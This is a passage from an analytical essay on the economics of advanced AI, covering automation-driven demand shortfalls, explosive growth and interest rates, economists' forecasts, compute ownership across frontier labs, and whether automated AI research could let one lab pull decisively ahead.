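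The waste in this example is large, but firms still earn slightly more than they did before AI. If AI cost more than $35 per task, they would earn less. The trap is therefore worst when AI can replace people but is still expensive.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that better AI deepens the problem, because each firm also hopes to take customers from its rivals. Their conclusion holds only while some tasks cost too much to automate. Suppose AI costs $1 per task and installing it costs no more than $64 for even the hardest task. Seven firms acting together would then automate everything, just as they would if they competed. Automation would no longer waste profits, but workers would be worse off than ever.

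The main objection is that somebody receives the money firms save. Economic Forces points out that a dollar of output is always a dollar of income, and that the owners of capital either spend their income or save it, and their savings finance investment such as data centres. *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, adds that AI owners can't earn billions unless prices are low enough for people to buy what they sell. Falling prices also make people's savings worth more, and new products give them reasons to spend.

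Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate that owners' spending replaces the lost demand if owners spend at least *ℓ*/*s* of their profits on the same firms' products, which is half in the example. They think owners spend too little for that. But their model covers one industry, and money that leaves it usually goes to another. Across a whole economy, demand falls short only if owners neither spend their income nor find anyone to invest it, and the central bank fails to make up the difference. This could happen in a panic, but it is hard to see why it would last while companies compete for money to build data centres.

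A lasting slump is easier to imagine in one region than in a whole country. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a local economy and finds that the loss of demand can disappear if workers quickly find new jobs nearby, but that jobs in other regions don't help local shops. If the new income goes to places with cheap energy and data centres, towns that depended on office work could decline for years while national spending grows.

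### What explosive growth would do to the value of future profits

Growth could become very fast if machines did research as well as production. Korinek and Suh build on work by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones to show how. More machines make more discoveries, which raise output, which pays for more machines. Let Γ be the share of research tasks that machines can do and Φ, as before, their share of production. Let θ measure how past discoveries affect new ones, with a negative value if the easy ideas go first. Growth keeps accelerating once

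Γ > (1 − Φ) × (1 − θ).

Suppose machines can do the same share of tasks in research as in production. That share has to be more than half if past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones (θ = 0), and more than three quarters if θ is −2.

In the mathematics, output then becomes infinite within a finite time. In practice, as Aghion, Jones and Jones stressed, any essential task that machines can't speed up would prevent this. If a research project has ten equally long steps and AI makes nine of them instant, the project goes only ten times as fast. Korinek and Suh leave out much of this effect because, for this result, they assume that more of one task can make up for a shortage of another more easily than in their wage scenarios. Natural resources also limit growth. If they account for 10% of production, doubling everything else raises output by only 87%. Unless technology keeps improving,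 the return on each new machine falls until nobody gains by building another.

Fast growth would make distant profits worth less today. At an interest rate *r*, a payment of *X* in *t* years is worth *X*/(1 + *r*)^*t* now. A profit of $1 trillion in ten years is worth about $614 billion at 5% interest and about $73 billion at 30%.

Interest rates would probably rise because people who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save. A standard formula is

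*r* = ρ + γ*g*,

where ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 2, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 5%, and growth of 14.5% gives 30%. A company whose profits keep pace with the economy is worth 1/(*r* − *g*) times its yearly profit. That is 33 times in the slow economy and about 6 times in the fast one. (If γ were below 1, fast growth would raise the multiple.)

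So a lab's investors cannot value the enormous profits of an explosive economy at today's interest rates. At today's rates, Anthropic would need $88 billion a year in profit to justify its $1.75 trillion valuation. At 30% interest, it would need $525 billion.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use long-term interest rates to infer what investors expect from AI. These rates would already be high if investors expected AI to bring explosive growth soon. They would also be high if investors expected AI to kill everyone, because people would save less if they didn't expect to live to use the money. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that inflation-adjusted interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it.

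Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, objects that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. If people expect their money to buy a cure in 2040 that isn't available at any price today, they have a reason to save more, and interest rates could fall.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Puzzlingly, long-term interest rates fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

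In the simplest version of the theory, this means that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also list explanations that fit faster growth. The gains may go to wealthy households that save a lot, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), as Andrews and Farboodi report, finds that rates fall after releases of closed models but rise after releases of open-weight ones. If investors think closed models concentrate the gains, this fits the explanation about wealthy savers but doesn't prove it.

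Low interest rates are weaker evidence against transformative AI than they seemed in 2023, because it is uncertain whether transformative AI would raise or lower them. A change of 0.1 points is also tiny compared with a jump from 5% to 30%. Investors appear to care about AI progress, but they have not priced in explosive economic growth.

### Whether people would still need money

OpenAI's warning to investors left open what role money would have after AGI. Rudolf Laine, who writes about AI, argued in a 2024 essay that capital would by default matter more than ever. He reasoned that money today often can't buy the talent or loyalty of the right people, but it could buy any amount of AI labour. Some readers replied that wealth has value only if somebody with power enforces the owner's claim to it. Both views can be right, because Laine was describing a world in which property rights survive.

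Smarter machines would make bargaining faster, but owners in such a world would still have to trade. If one company owns chips and another owns power stations, they have to agree how much electricity buys an hour of computing. That rate is a price, whatever unit they state it in. Money would still be useful because it lets each company buy from sellers that don't want what it has.

If one system controlled all the chips, power stations, land and factories, it would have nobody to trade with. It would still have to decide whether its next chip should go to medicine or housing, and it would do best when one more chip would do the same amount of good in either. Economists call the value of that extra chip its shadow price. It would guide the system's plan as a market price would, but nobody would pay or earn it. The system would decide what each person received, so savings could become worthless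 even though chips and land were still scarce.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner could collect the local knowledge that prices carry. A superintelligent system might collect far more of it than any government ministry could. It would still need to find out what people want, and giving everyone a budget to spend is a simple way to do that. Even a system that planned the whole economy might therefore keep something like money for consumers.

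### What economists forecast

The forecasts are much more modest than the models of full automation. The sceptical benchmark is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) later surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI company employees and policy researchers, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026 (numbers and dates from Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

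Every group's median forecast was growth of 2.5% a year, slightly above the usual baselines of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that economists gave very rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance. Even in that case, they expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, with the richest 10% owning 80% of all wealth, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

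Anthropic economists Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) model a wider range of outcomes in three scenarios, without forecasting which will happen. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

| Source | Case | Effect on growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | AI over ten years | At most 0.66% more productivity in total |
| Jones and colleagues | Modest change by 2030 | Less than 0.5 points a year more |
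| Karger and colleagues | Median forecast in every group | 2.5% a year |
| Karger and colleagues | Economists, rapid progress, 2050 | 3.5% a year |
| Jones and colleagues | Extreme change by 2030 | 15% a year |
| Korinek and Suh | After full automation | 18% a year |

Over 25 years, growth of 3.5% makes an economy 2.4 times as large, and growth of 18% makes it 63 times as large.

The economists did not forecast a collapse in work either. In 2025, 62.6% of American adults had a job or were looking for one. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that the economists expect this share to fall by 2050 to 59.2% with slow AI progress, 57.0% with moderate progress and 55.0% with rapid progress. AI thus accounts for about four points of the fall in the rapid case, though the range of uncertainty extends down to 45.5%.

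These numbers don't refute the models, because AI surpasses people at many tasks in the survey's rapid scenario, whereas wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model when machines can do all or nearly all tasks. The survey does show that experts would still disagree about the economy even if they knew how capable AI would become. Differences between the AI scenarios accounted for only 5.2% of the variation in their forecasts. Most of it came from disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect the economy, and nobody has data from an economy with superintelligence.

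### Which kinds of breakdown need a single winner

Wages could collapse without a sole winner, and a sole winner might soften the collapse. Wages can't rise above what employers pay for AI to do the same work, so people could earn up to $5 an hour if a monopolist charged that much, compared with $1 if a price war drove the price down that far.

The demand trap depends on competition between the firms that use AI. If one company made everything, it would bear all the lost sales itself and have no reason to automate too much. The trap would remain if a single lab sold AI to many competing firms, although the lab's profit margin could limit automation as the tax would. If the lab charged $60 for a task that costs it $30, the seven firms would automate only 35% of their tasks. The lab would keep the extra $30 per task, which a government could have spent on retraining if it had collected the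 money as a tax.

Explosive growth could come from one lab or many, and the high interest rates that came with it would reduce the present value of distant profits, even for a sole winner.

Money would become unnecessary only if a single party controlled the chips, energy, land and factories that people now trade with one another. Being the only lab with superintelligence would not by itself give Lab A that control, and as long as Lab A has customers, it has to charge them a price.

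## Estimating the compute needed and who has it

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence requires. It may take more chips than the world can make this decade, or today's data centres may already be large enough, with only the right software missing. Researchers can only measure related quantities, such as the compute labs use for training or what a brain can do, and reason from those. The amount matters to whether one lab would be the only winner because it affects how many labs can reach superintelligence and how much time separates them.

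### Extrapolating the largest training runs

The usual method is to take the largest training run so far and extend the trend. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released that model in July 2025. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave that rate in November. So *t* years after mid-2025 the largest run should use

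5 × 10^26 × 5^*t* FLOP.

That is 2.5 × 10^27 by mid-2026 and 1.25 × 10^28 by mid-2027. Epoch's 90% range for the growth rate is four to six times a year, which puts the mid-2027 figure between 8 × 10^27 and 1.8 × 10^28.

The starting estimate dates back to at least September 2025, when RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about who will pass 10^27 FLOP, used it for Grok 4. Labs rarely disclose training compute, so the newer figures are informal. One comes from *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, and is based on 300 megawatts, a fraction of what a leading lab had in late 2025. That much power runs about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. At 40% utilisation for three months, they perform about 1.3 × 10^27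 FLOP, roughly the figure given there as reasonable for Anthropic's Mythos model.

*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, uses the same figure for 2026 and projects 2 × 10^28 for 2028. These figures are about half the trend value for mid-2026 and a third of the trend value for mid-2028. They imply growth of just under four times a year.

Better algorithms would add to this by raising effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the gain from those algorithms. The forecast for 2028 assumes a model that uses a smaller fraction of its parameters for each token, which should double the value of each operation, but it also assumes that the lab will have less than a quarter of the training data it would like. The rough guess is that a fifteenfold gain in raw compute over two years will produce a twentyfold gain in effective compute.

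OpenAI broke the trend when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. It had found that more work on a model after its initial training brought larger gains. These figures also count only the final training run, and the experiments before it can use more compute. A bigger run doesn't guarantee a better model either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals. About a third of the growth in compute since 2018 has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI thinks this source of growth could end after 2027, because a lab that trains for too long finishes with an outdated model.

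Even a perfect forecast of training runs would only give the compute that labs will use. The compute needed for superintelligence could fall anywhere in the forecast range or above it.

### Comparing with brains and working back from scenarios

The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so some researchers use it to estimate the compute needed. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. A thirty-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so at that rate, learning everything an adult knows would take about 10^24 FLOP.

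Grok 4's training used 500 times the roughly 10^24 FLOP estimated for a human brain over a lifetime. Even at 10^17 FLOP per second, which Carlsmith thought the brain might plausibly need, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total. Since Grok 4 is not superintelligent, either today's training methods are much less efficient than a brain's, or a brain starts life with a great deal already worked out by evolution. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, covered the second possibility in her 2020 report on biological anchors by estimating the computation done by every nervous system in evolutionary history at about 10^41 FLOP. That is 10^17 times the 10^24 lifetime estimate, a range too wide for the method to rule out much.

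Other compute estimates come from scenarios of how superintelligence might arrive. In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast the size of the largest training cluster. He expected it to have one million H100s and draw one gigawatt in 2026, and to be ten times larger in 2028. In 2030, he expected a cluster of 100 million H100s that would cost over $1 trillion and draw 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production.

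Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 was good. As of November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest site at 1,037 megawatts. His forecast for 2028 looks too high for any single site, because the largest one under construction will reach 2,263 megawatts that year, less than a quarter of what he expected. But the trillion-dollar cluster was a forecast of investment, not of the compute needed for human-level AI, which he thought was plausible by 2027, long before anyone could build the cluster.

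In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a fictional lab trains one model with 10^27 FLOP and then builds data centres that can train the next with 10^28. The lab has superintelligence by the end of 2027. Most of the progress towards it comes from AI systems improving the software, so the result depends on how much they speed up research. These compute figures are starting assumptions of the scenario.

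The table gives the date at which each amount would arrive if training runs kept growing fivefold a year.

| Yardstick | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Trend reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A human lifetime of learning | 2020 | 10^24 | Already passed |
| The larger model in *AI 2027* | 2025 | 10^28 | Mid-2027 |
| Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster, run for three months | 2024 | 6 × 10^29 | End of 2029 |
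| The whole of evolution | 2020 | 10^41 | 2046 |

The last date is only arithmetic, since the world would run out of chips, power and money long before then.

### What the next run takes in chips, power and money

Analysts add up different kinds of chip by converting them to H100-equivalents. A chip that can do twice as many low-precision operations a second as an H100 counts as two. At 40% utilisation, one H100-equivalent performs about 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP in three months. The 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP that the trend gives for mid-2027 would therefore take about 2 million of them running for three months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* gives a similar figure, 2.5 million, for the largest run two years ahead.

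Epoch AI (2026) expects SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis to hold 1.82 million H100-equivalents, draw 1,531 megawatts and cost $58 billion when finished. At the same rates, 2 million H100-equivalents would draw about 1.7 gigawatts and cost about $64 billion.

Renting is cheaper for one run. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or roughly $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent it used. At that price the run would cost about $9 billion, if someone else had already built the data centres and was willing to rent them out.

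Lab A's $100 billion buys 3.1 million H100-equivalents at the price of Colossus 2. That is about 16% of all the AI compute that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025, close to the 15% in the example. If the world's stock triples in 2026, as Epoch expected in May, the same money buys about 5%. A lab therefore has to keep spending more to hold its share.

### How many copies a cluster could run

Once a lab has trained a model, it can use the same chips to run copies of it. Let *C* be the cluster's speed in FLOP per second, *u* its utilisation, *N* the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *s* the number of tokens each copy writes per second. Every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so

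copies = (*C* × *u*) / (2 × *N* × *s*).

A cluster with 10^21 FLOP per second, running at 30% utilisation, can produce 150 million tokens a second from a model with a trillion active parameters. That is enough for 3 million copies of the model to each write 50 tokens a second, far faster than anyone types. The cluster needs about 500,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

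Comparing AI copies with human researchers is another way to guess how much compute is needed. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. A copy that runs nonstop works nearly five times as many hours a year as a person. If each copy got as much done in an hour as a researcher does, 3 million copies would do about 1.6 times as much work as all those researchers combined. The assumption of equal hourly output is the weak point. Millions of mediocre researchers would not add up to one Einstein, and researchers of any kind also need equipment and experiments.

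The formula also leaves out the compute needed to process the documents, code or notes a copy reads before it writes. If a copy reads eight tokens for every one it writes, the cluster must process nine tokens for each token of output, so it can run only about 330,000 copies instead of 3 million.

Memory can cut the number further. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters in total, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Each time the rack generates a token, it must read all 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory, which takes nearly a millisecond. It can generate a token for many users in the same pass, so serving large groups together makes better use of the chips. But the rack must also read a separate record of the text each user's copy has processed, about 265 megabytes for 8,500 tokens. As these records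 grow, the processors spend more time waiting for data.

Epoch checked this model against 111 real tests and found that the chips achieved 65% of their stated computing speed and only 30% of their stated memory speed. It then estimated what all the world's chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation could produce at the end of 2025:

| Tokens read for 1,000 written | World output, tokens per second |
| --- | --- |
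| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Output falls by a factor of 40 between the first row and the last. If Lab A's model behaved the same way, its 330,000 copies would fall to about 8,000 on very long tasks. Labs can save earlier work so that a model doesn't have to reread everything, but the saved work takes up memory.

Newer hardware is relieving some of this. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the number of possible copies is rising faster than a count of operations alone would suggest.

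These numbers limit what Lab A could earn during its lead. To recover $100 billion in three months at a $4 margin, it would need more than 11 million copies working for customers. By the simple formula, that takes 1.9 million H100-equivalents, which a lab with 15% of the world's compute would have had at the end of 2025. If each copy reads eight tokens for every one it writes, it takes 17 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than all the AI chips then in operation. The cost of running a copy for an hour also rises, from about 33 cents to $3 at the $2 rental price, a range that includes the $1 used in the example.

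### Who owns the compute and who rents it

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because data centres take time to install them, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation, or 12 million if installation took six months. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter.

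OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the AI chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' chips, but DeepMind has to share them with Google's cloud customers, and Meta's lab with the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips each lab had for itself in December 2025. The last column shows each lab's share of the 16 million chips in operation.

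| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used under 40% of the world's AI compute. The rest ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, recommendation systems, image generators and scientific software. No lab clearly reached the 15% assumed for Lab A in the example, though OpenAI would be close if only 12 million H100-equivalents were running.

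The ranking may already be out of date. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and because its chips also improved, its computing power grew about 17-fold. But Anthropic is now growing faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

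All five labs have much more compute on the way. The table draws on the Epoch pages already named, the prospectus figures in Hindustan Times, and a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Lab | Compute commitments and plans |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion of compute in 2026; an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 |
| Anthropic | $111 billion with Google, at least $110 billion with Amazon, up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, $31 billion with Microsoft, and up to $86 billion for Nvidia chips from Nscale and Lambda |
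| Google DeepMind | A share of Google's own chips, of which Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, some of them for other labs |
| Meta | The 1,632-megawatt Hyperion site by 2028, plus rented capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2 at 1,531 megawatts by 2027, with part of its capacity let to Anthropic |

Like Google, SpaceXAI supplies computing power to a rival lab. It built its Colossus 1 site to train Grok, then agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic.

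No company has had the largest site for long. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI lists sites used by SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among those that have held it. Colossus 2 holds it now, although the site Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws more power.

The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Smugglers may have brought another 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be about a third of China's total, so China would have around 2 million, not much more than OpenAI has.

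China's own chips are also expensive to run. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). That is about two and a half times as much power and money per unit of computing as the finished Colossus 2 will take. Compute gives American labs a large advantage over Chinese labs but little advantage over one another.

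### What limits the supply

The compute used in training runs has grown fivefold a year, while the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year. Labs have made up the difference by taking a larger share of the chips and running them for longer, but they can't keep doing either indefinitely.

In an illustration by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five. From then on, they can grow only as fast as chip production. For them to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI is already speeding up the whole economy dramatically.

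AI chips are already scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion this year and still not meet demand. Epoch found that demand for tokens may be growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold, though it stresses that the demand figures are uncertain. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% by May. A lab that wants a record-sized training run must divert chips from serving paying customers or outbid other labs for them.

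Fast memory is a separate bottleneck, and it could be a severe one for China. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028, however good Huawei's processors are.

Power takes longest to arrange. A developer needs a grid connection, permits and electrical equipment before it can use any chips, so sites that already have these are valuable. The 2,263-megawatt site that Microsoft is building in Wisconsin will be able to draw nearly three times what the city of San Diego uses on average. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the companies behind the largest proposed campuses intend to build their own off-grid power supply.

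Money has been less of an obstacle than the sums suggest. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme of data centres, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how it raised the money. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys more than a gigawatt of Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic. Others lent $15.2 billion to build the data centres. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on them if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google made a similar promise for the data centres. Lenders with Broadcom's protection and first claim on repayment accepted 5.75% interest, while those with neither asked for 8.5%.

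This is encouraging for a lab in second place. It can buy $50 billion of equipment without having the money if a supplier wants to make the sale and will vouch for it. Chip suppliers have good reason to do that for more than one lab, because a single surviving customer could dictate prices to them.

### The dilemma for a sole winner

Suppose first that superintelligence takes an enormous amount of compute, more than any lab has today. Only a handful of companies can then get there, but they are close together. If one lab has *r* times the compute of another, and both multiply theirs by *g* every year, the smaller lab reaches any given level later by

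12 × ln(*r*) / ln(*g*) months.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.46 times Anthropic's compute, and both were roughly quadrupling theirs each year. Anthropic was therefore about 3.3 months behind, nearly the same gap as between Lab A and Lab B. By the same calculation, Google DeepMind was less than a month behind OpenAI, Meta about five months and SpaceXAI nine. These figures assume that all the labs have equally good methods and devote the same share of their chips to the biggest run. The compute estimates are also uncertain enough that the order could be different.

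Slower growth in compute lengthens the gaps between labs. If the labs run out of room to expand quickly and can only double their compute each year, Anthropic's gap grows from 3.3 months to 6.6 and SpaceXAI's from nine to 18. A very high threshold, which labs would reach only after the slowdown, therefore favors a sole winner somewhat more than a threshold they reach in 2027. But slower growth also gives a lab that started with fewer chips more time to raise money for extra ones.

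Now suppose that superintelligence takes only 10^26 FLOP with the right method. A lab could do that in three months with about 16,000 H100-equivalents, for roughly $70 million at the rental price of $2 per H100-hour. Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will have passed that much training compute by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Once the method was known, dozens of companies and quite a few universities could use it.

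A high compute threshold also tends to become easier for the third and fourth labs to reach over time, because chips give about 30% more computing for the money each year and better algorithms reduce the amount of computing needed.

So compute alone is unlikely to produce a lone winner. Lab A would need something its rivals couldn't buy, such as a secret method. If that method needed a tenth of the compute, a rival that started with the same chips, used ordinary methods and quadrupled its compute each year would take about 20 months to catch up. If the method needed half the compute, the lead would be six months. Either lead would end sooner if the secret leaked or someone else discovered the method.

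The alternative is to control the supply of compute. Nvidia comes closest, since its chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute according to Epoch AI, but it earns its money by selling to every lab. Among companies that have a frontier lab, Google is best placed. If it had given DeepMind all of its roughly 4 million operational H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, DeepMind would have had 2.3 times as much compute as OpenAI, equivalent to a lead of about seven months. To do so, Google would have had to cut off its cloud customers, including Anthropic, and run Search and YouTube without AI chips.

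## Working out whether a lead grows once AI does AI research

Lab A and Lab B have the same number of chips, so Lab A can pull away only by using them better. It might do that by having its own AI systems take over its research. The question of how far ahead this would put Lab A is part of an older debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

### The argument over takeoff speed

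In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between rival projects. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik. Bostrom thought a takeoff that lasted hours, days or weeks would almost certainly end before a second project began its own. If it lasted many years or decades, several projects would probably go through it together. If it lasted months or a few years, he thought either outcome was possible.

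The economist Robin Hanson expected power to stay widely spread. In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought one system might suddenly improve itself past everyone else, Hanson argued that progress comes from many small improvements found by different organisations, each of which gains by buying or copying what the others have found.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already extremely valuable. He therefore expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. By the time the most powerful systems arrived, many companies and governments would own systems nearly as good.

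Kokotajlo replied in 2019, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that the same lead in years gives a bigger advantage when progress is faster. If technology advances ten times as fast, a project that stays three years ahead has the advantage that a thirty-year lead would have given at the old pace. One project could therefore dominate even if takeoff is gradual and many others take part.

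His argument depends on the lead staying three years long. If rivals also learn from the leader ten times as fast, the lead shrinks to less than four months and the advantage is no bigger than before. So to tell whether the advantage grows, we need to know how quickly rivals copy the leader as well as how fast takeoff is.

### What three months are worth

If effective compute (chips and algorithms together) doubles every six months, a three-month lead gives Lab A 1.4 times its rival's effective compute. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lead gives Lab A 8 times its rival's effective compute.

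Doubling every six months is slower than some estimates of recent progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, puts the growth of training compute at about 4.5-fold a year and the reduction in compute needed, thanks to better algorithms, at about threefold a year. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 13.5 every year, or about 1.9 every three months.

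The table shows both labs going through a fast phase. Lab A automates its research in month 0, and Lab B does so in month 3. Each lab's doubling time falls from six months to one, stays there for nine months, and returns to six when the easy improvements run out.

| Month | Lab A's effective compute | Lab B's effective compute | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
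| 2 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 512 | 64 | 8 |
| 12 | 724 | 512 | 1.4 |

Lab B is three months behind in every row, but the amount Lab A gets done in three months varies. The ratio stops growing when Lab B automates its own research, and it falls back to 1.4 once both labs have been through the fast phase. Lab A therefore has a large advantage for at most about nine months, and a lasting win depends on what it does in that time.

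In month 3, Lab B is about to speed up as Lab A did, and it will need only three months to multiply its effective compute by eight. Someone watching at that point could easily misjudge the race, because at its old pace Lab B would need 18 months.

### What would make the lead itself longer

Lab A's lead in time grows only if Lab B takes longer than Lab A did to make the same progress.

Lab A could widen its lead by moving chips from customers to research. Suppose each lab gives a third of its chips to research, and Lab A raises its share to two thirds. That doubles its research compute but halves its sales. If its research then goes 50% faster, Lab A makes the same progress in six months that takes Lab B nine. Lab B started three months later, so it finishes six months after Lab A, and the lead has doubled. But Lab B can make the same switch, and it has a stronger reason to, since it would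 lose less in sales because customers already prefer Lab A.

A better method would have the same effect for as long as Lab A kept it secret. So would trouble at Lab B, such as investors withdrawing their money when they see it losing. But Lab A might choose to give up some of its lead to check that its systems are safe before letting them design their successors.

Luck also matters when research moves this quickly. Lab A would lose its entire lead if a failed training run set it back three months.

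### The research feedback equation

The fast phase in the table is an assumption. Whether it would happen depends on a contest between two effects: better AI does more research, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. Economists who study innovation write this as

growth rate of *S* = *A* × *R*^λ / *S*^β.

*S* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much a lab gets out of a given chip. *R* is the amount of research effort, and *A* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is 1 if twice the effort gives twice the progress, and less than 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas become scarce. Bostrom's formula had the same shape. He divided the effort applied to making a system more intelligent by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement.

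While people do the research, *R* grows slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of human research effort at about 4% a year. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, *R* rises in proportion to *S*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. The equation becomes

growth rate of *S* = *A* × *S*^(λ − β).

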